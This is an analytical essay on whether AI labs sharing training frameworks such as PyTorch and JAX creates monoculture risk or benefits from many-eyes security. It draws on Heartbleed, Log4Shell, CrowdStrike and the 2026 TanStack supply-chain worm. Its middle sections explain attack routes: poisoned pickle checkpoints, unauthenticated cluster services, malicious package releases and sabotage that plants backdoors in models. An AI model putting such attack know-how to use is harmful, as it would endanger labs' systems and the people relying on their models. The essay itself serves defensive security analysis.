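# Monoculture risk and many-eyes security in shared machine-learning training frameworks

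## What training frameworks are and how a fault in one reaches a lab

A training framework is a software library that developers use to write a machine-learning model's computations and run them across many chips. Two frameworks dominate work on large AI models. Facebook (now Meta) released PyTorch in 2017, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took it over in 2022. Google released JAX in 2018. Both are open source, so anyone can read the code, report mistakes and propose changes. The companies that build the most capable models (the "labs") therefore start from much of the same code, even though they compete.

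Security researchers call it a monoculture when most organisations run the same software and so share its weaknesses. Labs that share a framework have correlated exposure, meaning they tend to be vulnerable at the same time for the same reason, much as a field sown with one variety of wheat is open to a single blight. Open-source developers have long argued that sharing code also makes it safer, because people find and fix flaws sooner in code that many of them read and test. This claim is known as many-eyes security. Both claims can be true, since a library can have fewer flaws than any private alternative and still expose all its users to the ones that remain. The disagreement is about the size of each effect, which depends a good deal on how the software works.

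### One training step, from Python to the network

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, together with a recipe for turning text into a prediction of the next fragment of text. Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The program takes a batch of text, computes the model's predictions and measures how wrong they are with a single number, the loss. It then works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how a small change would alter the loss, and it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

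w_new = w_old − η·g

Here g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. The update rules labs use in practice track more quantities but have the same basic form.

An engineer usually writes only the code that computes the model's predictions, in Python. The framework records the operations in that code and derives the gradient from them using the chain rule. This automatic differentiation is much of the reason frameworks exist. It also means that nobody at the lab wrote the gradient calculation by hand, so the lab has no second version to check the framework's result against.

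In PyTorch's default "eager" mode, the framework handles each operation as Python reaches it. When a line of the script multiplies two matrices, PyTorch checks their shapes and number formats, picks a kernel (a small program that runs on the chip itself) and puts it in the chip's queue. On an NVIDIA graphics processor, or GPU, the kernel for a matrix multiplication typically comes from cuBLAS, a library that NVIDIA distributes without its source code. Someone who can read all of PyTorch's code may therefore be unable to read the code it calls to do the multiplication.

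Running operations one at a time is slow because each intermediate result has to be written to the chip's memory and read back. A framework can instead capture a long sequence of operations as a graph and pass it to a compiler, which merges and reorders them. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. A PyTorch component called Dynamo captures the graph, a translation layer rewrites it in an intermediate language called StableHLO, and Google's XLA compiler turns the result into machine code. On GPUs, PyTorch normally uses its own compiler, Inductor, which generates kernels in the GPU programming language Triton. In the *TorchTPU* tests, even a lighter technique that merges operations on the fly, without capturing the whole graph, ran 50 to more than 100 per cent faster than one-at-a-time execution. Labs seem unlikely to give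 up that speed to make their software easier to audit.

The last stage is communication. In the simplest arrangement, each of N chips holds a copy of the model, works on its own slice of the batch and computes its own gradient. Before anyone updates a weight, the chips exchange gradients and take the average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

On NVIDIA hardware, a library called NCCL exchanges data between chips. Google connects its TPUs through dedicated links in a two- or three-dimensional grid with opposite edges joined. Models too large for one chip need more elaborate schemes that also split the weights across chips. Basile and colleagues discuss clusters on the order of 100,000 chips.

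Averaging gradients across chips shrinks an error on one chip, but not an error that the framework's code causes on all of them. If one of N chips is defective and its gradient is off by an amount e, the average is off by e/N, and every chip applies that smaller error to its copy of the weights. If a mistake in the framework's code puts the same error e on every chip, the average is off by the full e, however many chips there are.

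### The layers of the stack

Engineers call the whole pile of software under a training job the stack. The table sets out two typical versions of it.

| Layer | What it does | PyTorch on NVIDIA GPUs | JAX on Google TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages | Load data, define models, save progress, schedule jobs | DeepSpeed, Ray, Safetensors | Flax, Optax, Grain, Orbax |
| Framework | Tracks operations, derives gradients, spreads work over chips | PyTorch | JAX |
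| Compiler | Turns graphs of operations into fast chip code | Inductor, Triton | XLA |
| Vendor libraries and drivers | Supply kernels, run the chip, move data between chips | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL, CUDA driver | Google's TPU runtime |
| Operating system | Controls files, memory, processes and network access | Linux | Linux |

The columns overlap. JAX also runs on GPUs, where XLA calls many of the NVIDIA libraries that PyTorch calls. A PyTorch job on a TPU uses the software in the left-hand column at the top of the stack and that in the right-hand column from the compiler down. Two labs can therefore use different frameworks and still share a flaw in XLA, NCCL or Linux.

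### Which lab uses which framework

The labs do not all train on one framework, though the usual worry about monoculture assumes that the whole industry does. Google trains its Gemini models with JAX. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, and its 2026 card for a newer model, *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, both include the sentence "Training was done using JAX and ML Pathways." Pathways coordinates the training job and, according to Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX*, can do so across tens of thousands of chips.

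Anthropic uses several frameworks. Anthropic (2026) lists computing from Amazon and Google and "development frameworks including PyTorch, JAX, and Triton" in its Transparency Hub entry for Claude Sonnet 5. The list doesn't show how the company divides work among the frameworks, which might be by chip, team or stage of training. The entries for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and the three 5.5 models have no corresponding line.

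The best-known statements from other labs about their frameworks are older. OpenAI announced in January 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch. Meta created PyTorch and publishes PyTorch code for its Llama models. When xAI introduced Grok in November 2023, it described a custom stack built on JAX, the programming language Rust and the cluster manager Kubernetes. DeepSeek said in its December 2024 report on V3 that its own engineers had written the training framework. Any of these labs may have changed frameworks since.

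Labs therefore fall into at least two large groups, with one major lab in both. But a list of which labs use which framework is a poor guide to whether the same flaw would affect several of them. Two labs on PyTorch might run versions a year apart, or one might have replaced the component that contains the flaw, and labs seldom publish their version numbers or local changes.

PyTorch's reach is also growing. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) announced on 20 October 2026 an open-source collaboration between Google and Meta that runs PyTorch natively on TPUs. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use it in production, both to train models and to run finished ones. In the simplest case, a developer moves a program over by changing the word "cuda" (NVIDIA's platform) to "tpu". An earlier bridge between PyTorch and TPUs, available since 2020, required intrusive code changes and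 had no eager mode. A day before the TorchTPU announcement, *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon was opening TorchNeuron, a similar tool for its Trainium chips, to all developers.

Access to TPUs is a weaker reason to learn JAX than it used to be. Labs might respond by drifting towards PyTorch, though this is a guess. Frameworks would then become more uniform as the chips beneath them become more varied. Simpson gives "No JAX dependencies in the runtime" as a design rule of Google's TorchTPU, so a flaw in JAX itself shouldn't ordinarily reach a PyTorch user on a TPU, unless that user writes custom kernels with JAX's tools, which TorchTPU allows. A flaw in XLA could reach users of either framework.

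The PyTorch Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that looks after PyTorch, is also bringing together packages used around the framework. It took in DeepSpeed, vLLM and Ray during 2025, and Helion and Safetensors in April 2026. Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and the chip designer Cambricon joined as members in September 2026. Their membership is evidence of interest in PyTorch, but only weak evidence of what these companies use to train their largest models.

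### Flaws, compromises and updates

Shared code can contain two kinds of fault. A flaw is an accidental mistake, whether or not an attacker can exploit it. A compromise is a deliberate malicious change to the code or its published packages. To exploit a flaw, an attacker has to discover it and then find a way to reach it inside each lab. An attacker who plants a compromise can skip both steps, because the malicious code arrives with the software and executes when someone installs or runs it.

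Security flaws usually receive a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same problem. A mistake that only makes a gradient slightly wrong usually doesn't get one, because an attacker gains nothing from it. CVE counts therefore leave out a kind of fault that matters a lot in training.

A fault of either kind passes from the project that publishes the code (upstream) to the organisations that build on it (downstream) only when someone downstream adopts the new version. Many organisations delay this by pinning, which means fixing a dependency at one version so that new releases aren't installed automatically. Some go further and keep a private fork, a modified copy of the project into which their engineers must merge upstream fixes. Both practices can keep a malicious release out for a while, but they can also leave an old flaw in place after upstream has fixed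 it.

### The ways in

The least obvious route is a saved model. During training, the program regularly saves the model's weights to a file called a checkpoint so that the run can resume after a crash. PyTorch has traditionally stored checkpoints with pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. Loading a pickle file runs instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other Python functions, including ones that delete files or open network connections. An attacker could therefore take control of a machine when a researcher loads an outside model to compare it with the lab's own, or when the lab resumes training from a checkpoint that the attacker has altered in storage.

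Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, closes this route by storing only the numbers and an index to them. It is among the most widely used formats for distributing models, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). Since early 2025, PyTorch has also limited by default what a pickle checkpoint can do, but researchers have still found flaws in the code that loads checkpoints.

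Attackers can also exploit the cluster's internal network. Machines that train a model together have to find one another and exchange data constantly, so each runs services that accept connections. PyTorch's maintainers warn in their security policy that these services are for internal networks only because, for the sake of speed, they neither check who is connecting nor encrypt messages. Labs therefore have to block outside access to the cluster. Somebody who already has a foothold inside, through a stolen password or a badly configured monitoring tool, may still be able to run code on the machines that hold the weights. The same technique would work at any lab with the same arrangement, though the attacker would need a separate foothold in each.

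A malicious package removes that last obstacle. Python developers install most of their software from a public index, PyPI, and one training job can pull in scores of packages that nobody at the lab chose individually. Real Python's *AI News (Oct 17–23)* (2026) reported that attackers got a tainted release of LiteLLM, version 1.107.0, onto PyPI. LiteLLM connects programs to many companies' models and isn't a training framework, but users install it from the same index. The release included a file named cook.pth that stole credentials. Python reads .pth files every time it starts and executes any line that begins with an import command, so a file like this can act even if the user's program never uses the package that included it.

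The remaining route needs no attacker. A kernel might, for example, drop the last few numbers of a row whenever the row's length isn't a multiple of 128. Nothing would crash. The loss would still fall, because training adjusts the weights around the error, and the lab would end up with a somewhat worse model and no reason to suspect the software. Obvious failures are easier to deal with. TorchTPU has a slow debugging mode, which Basile and colleagues recommend for tracking down mismatched shapes, memory exhaustion and results that aren't valid numbers. A result that is valid but slightly wrong produces none of these symptoms. Simpson reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face's site run on TorchTPU without special preparation, but a model can run and still return the wrong numbers.

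### Four harms

A lab faces four kinds of loss, of which only the theft of model weights cannot be reversed. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. The thief then has the product of the whole training run and can take as long as needed to remove the model's safety training.

The most common harm is lost working time. A crash, a corrupted checkpoint or an emergency rebuild after an intrusion leaves expensive machines idle. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, even when idle. Labs notice this harm immediately and can reduce part of the loss by saving checkpoints more often.

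To sabotage a model during training, an attacker must be able to alter the data, the gradients or the saved weights. The attacker can then make the model worse or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. The lab may release a backdoored model to millions of people without knowing.

An honest mistake anywhere in the stack can produce wrong results that go undetected. These can degrade the model, and they can also distort the lab's safety tests, which run on the same software. If a numerical error makes a model look less capable than it is, the lab may conclude that the model needs fewer safeguards. Such an error can be very hard to tell from careful sabotage, because the engineers see a model that is slightly off and have to find the line of code responsible before they can ask whether the error was deliberate.

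## The case that dependence on one framework is dangerous

Security researchers developed the argument against software monoculture in a dispute over Windows, more than a decade before PyTorch existed. Its best-known statement is *CyberInsecurity*, by seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They considered Windows' share of consumer client software sales in the United States, then 94 per cent, a danger in itself. Their publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had raised the same worry during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, so the work was political from the start. Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @stake after the paper appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

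### The argument about Windows

Copies of the same program have the same flaws. If every target runs the same system, an attacker can work out one way in and reuse it everywhere, rather than having to find out what each target runs and work out a way into each kind of system. Geer and colleagues used this to explain why NIMDA and Slammer, two worms that copied themselves from machine to machine, spread so fast. Nearly every computer had the same weaknesses, so the worms' writers had to guess very little about the next machine.

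On this view, reuse threatens a whole society when the attack also spreads by itself. Geer (2003), in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, compared this spread to an epidemic, because each computer that falls to the attack starts attacking others. A worm spreads most easily when all machines are exactly alike, because it needs no rules for choosing a method and only has to find machines it hasn't reached yet.

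Engineers usually guard against failure by keeping a spare. That works for random faults, since two machines rarely break down on the same day, but a spare with the same flaw is vulnerable to the same attack. Geer and colleagues concluded that protecting against cascading failures requires machines of a different kind. If a lab runs two clusters on the same version of PyTorch, the second can take over when the first loses power, but an attack that exploits a flaw in that version will work on both.

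They also expected known flaws to pile up because two groups of users stop installing fixes, those who lack the skill and those who run systems too important to change casually. The Slammer worm used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier.

One part of the 2003 case doesn't apply to frameworks. Geer and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones, taking Microsoft's code to be four to six times as large and assuming that complexity grows with the square of size. This is a rough estimate about one company's engineering. Even if it were wrong, identical machines would still fail together, and PyTorch could be very well written and still be a monoculture.

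### The remedies

Geer and colleagues wanted to make it easier to leave Microsoft. Under their proposal, the company would have to publish the specifications that let other software work with its own, and offer Office on Linux and Mac OS as well as Windows. They also proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the installed machines in a critical industry or in government. They didn't want to split Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because they thought this would only produce two monopolies.

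Their claim that the cap "would moot monoculture risk" seems too strong. Researchers who measured the Slammer worm found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. A worm that tries addresses at random finds victims half as often when half as many machines are vulnerable, so the doubling time would have risen to about 17 seconds. The other half of the machines would have escaped infection, which is worth a great deal, but the vulnerable half would still have been infected long before anyone could respond.

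Dave Aucsmith, then a security technologist at Microsoft, argued in a reply published alongside Geer's essay that diversity has a cost. He pointed out that an airline standardises its fleet to make it cheaper to buy and maintain, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case a design defect grounds one of them. Slammer disrupted operations at Continental Airlines in 2003, and the company considered moving some of its systems off Windows. Its director of information security told eWeek that the decision "came down to economics", since each additional platform needed its own specialists. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, agreed in the same article that monoculture is cheaper, but still thought it less secure.

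In 2006 Microsoft announced a less expensive kind of variety. Windows Vista would place key areas of memory at random addresses, so that an exploit that depends on a fixed address would fail on most machines. This is artificial diversity, automatic variation between copies of one program, and Geer called it "real vindication". It is only a partial remedy for frameworks. Random addresses hinder an attacker who exploits a flaw from outside, but they don't protect against a malicious release, which the user's own machine runs as ordinary code, or a kernel that returns wrong results.

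### What common failure has looked like

Heartbleed, which became public on 7 April 2014, is a good test of the claim that identical systems share flaws, because researchers measured how far it reached. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt connections. A visitor's computer could send the server a short message and a number giving its length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the number matched the message's actual length, so anyone who sent a few characters and claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes also got back whatever lay next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or cryptographic keys.

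The flaw had been in released versions for two years. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that 24 to 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, along with at least 44 of the top 100. Other encryption libraries, including GnuTLS and NSS, either rejected the bad message or lacked the feature. Sites that relied on them escaped, as Geer's argument would predict.

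The same measurements show that market share can overstate how many systems a flaw affects. One of the groups that discovered Heartbleed had guessed that 66 per cent of encrypted sites were vulnerable, which was the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, two web servers that commonly use OpenSSL. The true figure was lower, partly because some sites still ran versions of OpenSSL from before the mistake. A count of labs that use PyTorch would probably overstate the reach of a PyTorch flaw in the same way.

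Once the flaw was public, attackers anywhere could use it. Durumeric and colleagues examined traffic records from four sites and found no attempts to exploit it before the announcement. Afterwards they found attempts from almost 700 sources, the first within a day. All but five of the top 100 sites had installed the fix within 24 hours, but almost two months later, 3 per cent of encrypted sites in the top million still hadn't.

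Log4Shell, from December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that programs use to keep a record of events. Developers had built Log4j into millions of systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the flaw. The library treated certain text as an instruction to fetch code from an outside address and run it. An attacker only had to get a server to record that text, for instance by typing it into a login box. Many organisations didn't know they had Log4j, because it had come inside other products. The board expected unpatched copies to survive for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*.

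A faulty update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and downloads new detection rules automatically. A mistake in one rules file crashed the computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

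Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. So software with a far smaller market share than Windows can cause a very large common failure, if important organisations use it and every copy updates itself within the hour. Training frameworks don't update themselves this way. Each lab chooses when to change versions, and two labs seldom choose the same day.

### One compromise, several AI developers

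In May 2026, attackers reached at least two AI developers, OpenAI and the French company Mistral, by compromising TanStack. TanStack is a collection of free libraries for building the parts of websites and apps that users see. It is not a training framework, and ordinary training jobs don't use it. But AI companies also build websites and apps, and TanStack has more than 177 million downloads a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*.

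Attackers took over the automated process that TanStack used to publish its packages on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, without stealing an npm password. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) retells the project's own account. On 10 May an attacker copied one of TanStack's code repositories, renamed the copy and proposed a harmless-looking change to the original. GitHub, which hosts the code, can run automatic jobs whenever someone proposes a change. One of TanStack's jobs ran the outsider's code with the real project's privileges, a setting known to be dangerous.

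That code altered a cache of downloaded packages that GitHub keeps between jobs to save time, but it didn't change TanStack's source files. The job that publishes new TanStack releases used the same cache. The next day the maintainers accepted some unrelated changes, and the release job started. It loaded the altered cache, which let the attacker's code run inside the job. The code searched the machine's memory for the short-lived token that authorises publication and used it to publish directly to npm. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May, 84 malicious versions of 42 packages appeared there, two for each package, according to OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026).

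All of the packages had valid provenance certificates, which are signed records of the repository and build process that produced a package. These certificates are meant to expose counterfeit packages, but here they were accurate, because the right process in the right repository had built the packages while an attacker's code was running inside it. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project that maintains the standard behind these certificates, acknowledges that a check for the expected builder would have passed.

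Several reports had said that the certificates met the standard's Build Level 3. SLSA replied that the publishing system met only Level 2, which confirms where a package came from but doesn't require the system to keep builds separate. Level 3 requires that one build be unable to contaminate another's cache or access the signing credentials, and SLSA argues that a system meeting it would have blocked the attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its argument looks right for this route of attack. A lab that checks certificates before installing packages could still install malicious code, because systems at both levels can produce a valid certificate for code that was malicious before the build began.

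When a developer installed one of the packages, the malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and other machines, and sent them out through an encrypted messaging network. It then found the packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. This closely resembles the cascade Geer described in 2003, except that the malware spread through publishing rights instead of network connections. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages. Outside researchers noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, but TanStack admitted that discovery might have taken much longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests.

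OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported malware on two employees' devices. The attackers got into a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and took some credentials. Those repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update by 12 June. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or had altered its software. OpenAI was already rolling out settings that refuse very new packages, which would have prevented the download, but the two devices didn't have them yet.

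Mistral (2026) traced its part of the attack to one developer's device and reported no impact on its infrastructure. But within hours, the worm had spread from a JavaScript web library to Mistral's packages, including one for Python, the main language of machine learning. Infected versions were on npm and on PyPI, the Python index, for about three hours each. The npm versions didn't work because they called a missing file. On Linux, a program that imported the PyPI version would download a second file, named after the popular machine-learning library Transformers, and run it to steal credentials.

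Mistral later confirmed, in a press statement quoted by TechRadar, that the attackers had compromised a code management system but not its core repositories. It said that hosted services, user data and research environments were untouched. TeamPCP, the group behind the attack, offered to sell about 450 Mistral repositories for $25,000 and advertised them as including code for training models. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted at the time that no public evidence showed the files were genuine.

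Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, fared worse than OpenAI. It replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken on 11 May but missed one. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), attackers began using that credential three days later to copy all the company's repositories, and then demanded a ransom. They didn't reach customers' production systems. The same malicious packages led to the loss of some credentials at OpenAI and the theft of all Grafana Labs' private code, and the difference was partly due to how thoroughly each company cleaned up.

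### From web libraries and Windows to frameworks

How much an attacker saves when several labs share a framework depends on two costs. Let F be the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, and A the cost of getting that exploit to a vulnerable machine inside one lab. With n labs on one framework the attacker pays F once and A each time:

shared: F + nA

With n separate frameworks the attacker pays both each time:

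separate: n(F + A)

Sharing a framework saves the attacker (n − 1)F. As an invented example, if there are five labs, F is $1 million and A is $10 million, sharing cuts the attacker's total cost from $55 million to $51 million, or about 7 per cent. If A is close to zero, it cuts the total from about $5 million to $1 million. So the monoculture argument is weak when each lab is hard to enter and strong when the attack can get inside at no extra cost. The clearest example of an attack that gets inside this way is a malicious release of the framework, because the labs' own engineers install it.

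The argument about cascades applies less neatly to training frameworks. Slammer could spread between companies because their machines were all on the internet, but one lab's training cluster has no reason to accept connections from another's. The argument applies well within a single cluster, where thousands of identical machines accept one another's messages without checking who sent them. Between labs, an infection would more plausibly spread as the TanStack worm did, through people who publish packages. Google develops JAX, Meta's engineers contribute to PyTorch, and OpenAI created Triton, which Anthropic lists among its own tools. An attacker who stole publishing credentials from the right engineer at one lab might be able to infect a package that its competitors install, though nobody has publicly reported such a case.

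Labs also resemble the second of Geer's two groups that fall behind on fixes. A team partway through a months-long training run has good reasons not to update the framework, so a known flaw could stay unpatched at several labs at the same time.

The TanStack case supports the general argument better than it supports any remedy aimed at frameworks. One compromise reached several competing developers on the same day, but it would have reached OpenAI and Mistral whether they trained on PyTorch, JAX or their own framework. If regulators applied the 50 per cent cap to frameworks, every lab could comply and still install the same web library or the same version of Linux.

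### A shared flaw is not a shared breach

A lab's head of security might accept all of this and still doubt that one flaw would harm many labs at once. A flaw in PyTorch is useless to an attacker who can't reach a machine running it, and a sensible lab keeps those machines off the public internet. Labs also run different versions with different settings, so one exploit may not work everywhere. In the terms used above, A is large and varies from lab to lab.

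Log4Shell is good evidence that a widely shared flaw need not lead to equally widespread breaches. It was about as bad as a shared flaw can be, easy to exploit and present in millions of systems. Yet when the review board reported in July 2022, seven months after the disclosure, there had been no sign of any major cyberattack based on it, according to Insurance Journal (2022). A quiet theft might leave no sign, however, and the board expected attackers to exploit the flaw for years.

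The statements from OpenAI and Mistral don't show how well a training cluster's isolation would hold up against a deliberate attack. Both companies reported that their most important systems were untouched, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But the malware was built to collect credentials from developers' computers and build machines, and neither company described any attempt to move from those machines into a training cluster.

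Even an isolated cluster needs software and data from outside, and staff bring them in. A lab that cuts its machines off from PyPI will usually keep an internal copy of the packages it needs, and that copy will include a malicious release if it was made while the release was available. Attackers have already published malicious versions of machine-learning packages under the packages' real names. Mistral warned customers with private mirrors, caches or ready-made system images to check them for the infected version. Staff also bring in outside checkpoints, which can carry an attacker's code too.

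Differences in configuration protect less against this route, because code that runs on import doesn't depend on which features a lab has switched on. The infected Mistral package's only notable requirement was that the machine run Linux, which excludes most laptops but practically no training clusters.

Isolating the cluster from the internet would still have stopped that package, because it had to download its second file from an outside address. Stealing credentials or weights also requires an outside connection to send them out. An attacker who wants to corrupt a model doesn't need one, since the whole attack can fit inside the package. Isolation therefore does more to prevent theft than sabotage, and a sabotaged release of a shared framework could damage models at several labs even if their clusters were all isolated.

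## The case for one shared framework

If labs used different frameworks instead of sharing PyTorch, each framework would have fewer users to report its mistakes and fewer engineers to fix them, and every one of them might end up easier to attack. That possibility is a reason to share PyTorch, even though a sabotaged release might harm several labs at once.

### Many testers

The programmer Eric Raymond gave many-eyes security its slogan in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. In a longer, more careful version, Raymond wrote that, given enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds pointed out that one person usually finds the problem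 and another sees the fix, and that finding the problem is harder.

Raymond explained why a crowd can look for bugs without slowing a project down. Extra programmers often slow a project because they have to coordinate, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, while 100 people form 4,950. But people hunting for bugs mostly need to talk only to a coordinating developer, so a project can use thousands of them. Each new user also stresses the program in a slightly different way.

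A small calculation gives a sense of the effect. If each of n users independently has a chance p of hitting a particular flaw and reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting a given flaw, an in-house framework with 300 users has about a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one report, while a shared one with 10,000 users has a better than 99.99 per cent chance.

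But only users who can trigger the flaw count towards n. A student with one GPU will never see a mistake that appears only when 20,000 chips exchange gradients. For that flaw, n may be a handful of labs, and some of them may fix it in a private fork without telling anyone. Raymond's law also depends on somebody noticing the problem, and a slightly wrong gradient is hard to notice.

Raymond's own evidence for the law was weak. He argued that if it were false, a system as complex as Linux, with so many contributors, should have collapsed under its bugs. Linux's survival suggests that open development can produce reliable software, but it doesn't establish that almost every flaw surfaces quickly. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years. We would need to measure how many people actually examine framework code, and attackers can read it too. The security engineer Ross Anderson showed that, under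 idealised assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

### One system and the people who guard it

Marcus Ranum, who designed some of the first commercial firewalls, attacked the 2003 report on Windows soon after it appeared. In *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, a post to a security mailing list, Ranum (2005) called the idea of monoculture in software "ridiculous". He also thought the many competing versions of Linux showed that administration costs rise sharply as systems become more varied.

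Security staff are scarce, so the case for one shared framework is not only about money. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) asked whether a company's staff could secure eight different web servers and five databases better than one of each. Mike Gunderloy, the developer who wrote it, added that software differs from a blighted potato crop because engineers can repair it during an attack. When labs share a framework, the same repair works for every lab that installs it.

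Bruce Schneier, who signed the 2003 report, later conceded much of this. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) still calls monoculture dangerous but identifies three flaws in the argument against it.

One flaw was to treat computers that run the same software as identical, when they have different firewalls, settings and fixes. Schneier's example was the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 per cent. Ranum had made the same point in 2003. Someone at a 2004 debate on monoculture replied that Ranum put too much faith in the diversity of Windows software, according to notes by the blogger chd (2004). For training frameworks, both views could be right, since labs differ but the machines inside one cluster are nearly identical.

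Schneier also thought the 2003 argument had understated the cost of diversity. Maintaining two operating systems wouldn't cost quite twice as much as maintaining one, since some knowledge carries over, but he argued that one system locked down by experts is much safer than two run by less expert staff. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria?* (2003) had also noted that a company that adds a second system must track vulnerabilities in both.

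His remaining objection was that two systems provide very little diversity. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, and "two is little better than one". A second system can even make a network less secure, because an attacker can get in through whichever is weaker. Suppose each of two frameworks has an independent 10 per cent chance of letting an attacker into a lab in a given year. A lab that uses both faces a risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, rather than 10. Anthropic, which lists both PyTorch and JAX, has to worry about flaws in either. Rich (2010), in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity*, described the general trade-off, in which diversity makes a single catastrophic failure less likely but adds places where something can fail.

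Commenters on Schneier's blog copy, *Software Monoculture*, pointed out that a farmer can grow one variety of potato as long as the neighbours grow others. Similarly, each lab could use a single framework, and pay for only one set of experts, while the industry as a whole used several. This seems a good answer to Schneier's points about cost and weak links, which concern diversity inside one organisation. His remark about the number two is also less convincing when there are only a few labs, because a second framework could mean that a flaw reaches half of them instead of all.

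Scarce expertise is still a reason to share one framework, because much of the work of securing an open-source framework happens upstream, where engineers from rival companies repair the same code. If, for illustration, only 50 people in the world knew such software well enough to secure it, five separate frameworks would have an average of ten each. A lab that left PyTorch would also stop getting fixes that its competitors had paid for.

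Securosis, a security research firm, sided with Ranum in 2010 for another reason. It saw no reason to expect many small software makers to write safer code than one large one, since the same kinds of mistakes turn up everywhere. If software were more varied, attackers would need more time for each target but would still get in. That matters for labs because a thief who wants model weights may need to break into only one of them.

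### Three classes of attack

These arguments treat all attacks as alike. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not to be confused with Schneier), computer scientists at Cornell University, thought this was why the debate had stalled. The US Air Force was planning to put virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers, and its chief information officer wanted to know the risks. On 30 October 2007, Birman and Schneider gathered 18 speakers from companies and universities to discuss them. They reported their findings in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), where they sorted attacks by whose mistake had let the attacker in.

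A configuration attack exploits a mistake by the person who set up the software. Monoculture helps because experts can design one locked-down setup and copy it everywhere. If people set up each machine separately, somebody will probably make a mistake. With 200 machines and a 1 per cent chance of a mistake on each, the chance of at least one mistake is about 87 per cent.

In a training cluster, the mistake could be exposing PyTorch's unprotected internal services to the internet. An engineer who can't get a job to start on rented machines might open them to connections from any address as a test, then forget to close them. Anyone who finds the opening by scanning the internet may be able to run code on the cluster. If all labs used PyTorch, its maintainers and the cloud companies could test one launch script that accepts connections only from the private network, and every lab could start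 from it. A lab with an in-house stack would have to write and check its own script.

However, this benefit comes from sharing a configuration, which a shared framework doesn't guarantee. The Air Force could require the same settings on every desktop, but nobody can require that of competing labs. They may therefore share all of PyTorch's flaws while each makes its own configuration mistakes. They could also all copy a mistake in the shared script.

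A technology attack exploits an error in a program's design or code. Monoculture makes this worse because the same exploit may work on every copy. For example, the C++ code that loads a checkpoint might set aside 4,096 bytes for a model's description, then copy in as many bytes as the file specifies. An attacker could publish an interesting model with an oversized description and wait for researchers at several labs to open it. If each lab had written its own loader, the attacker would have to look for a different mistake in each.

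A trust attack exploits machines that accept requests from one another with little checking. Birman and Schneider called a group of such machines an enclave and argued that diversity inside it helps the attacker, because different machines have different flaws and the attacker needs only one to get in.

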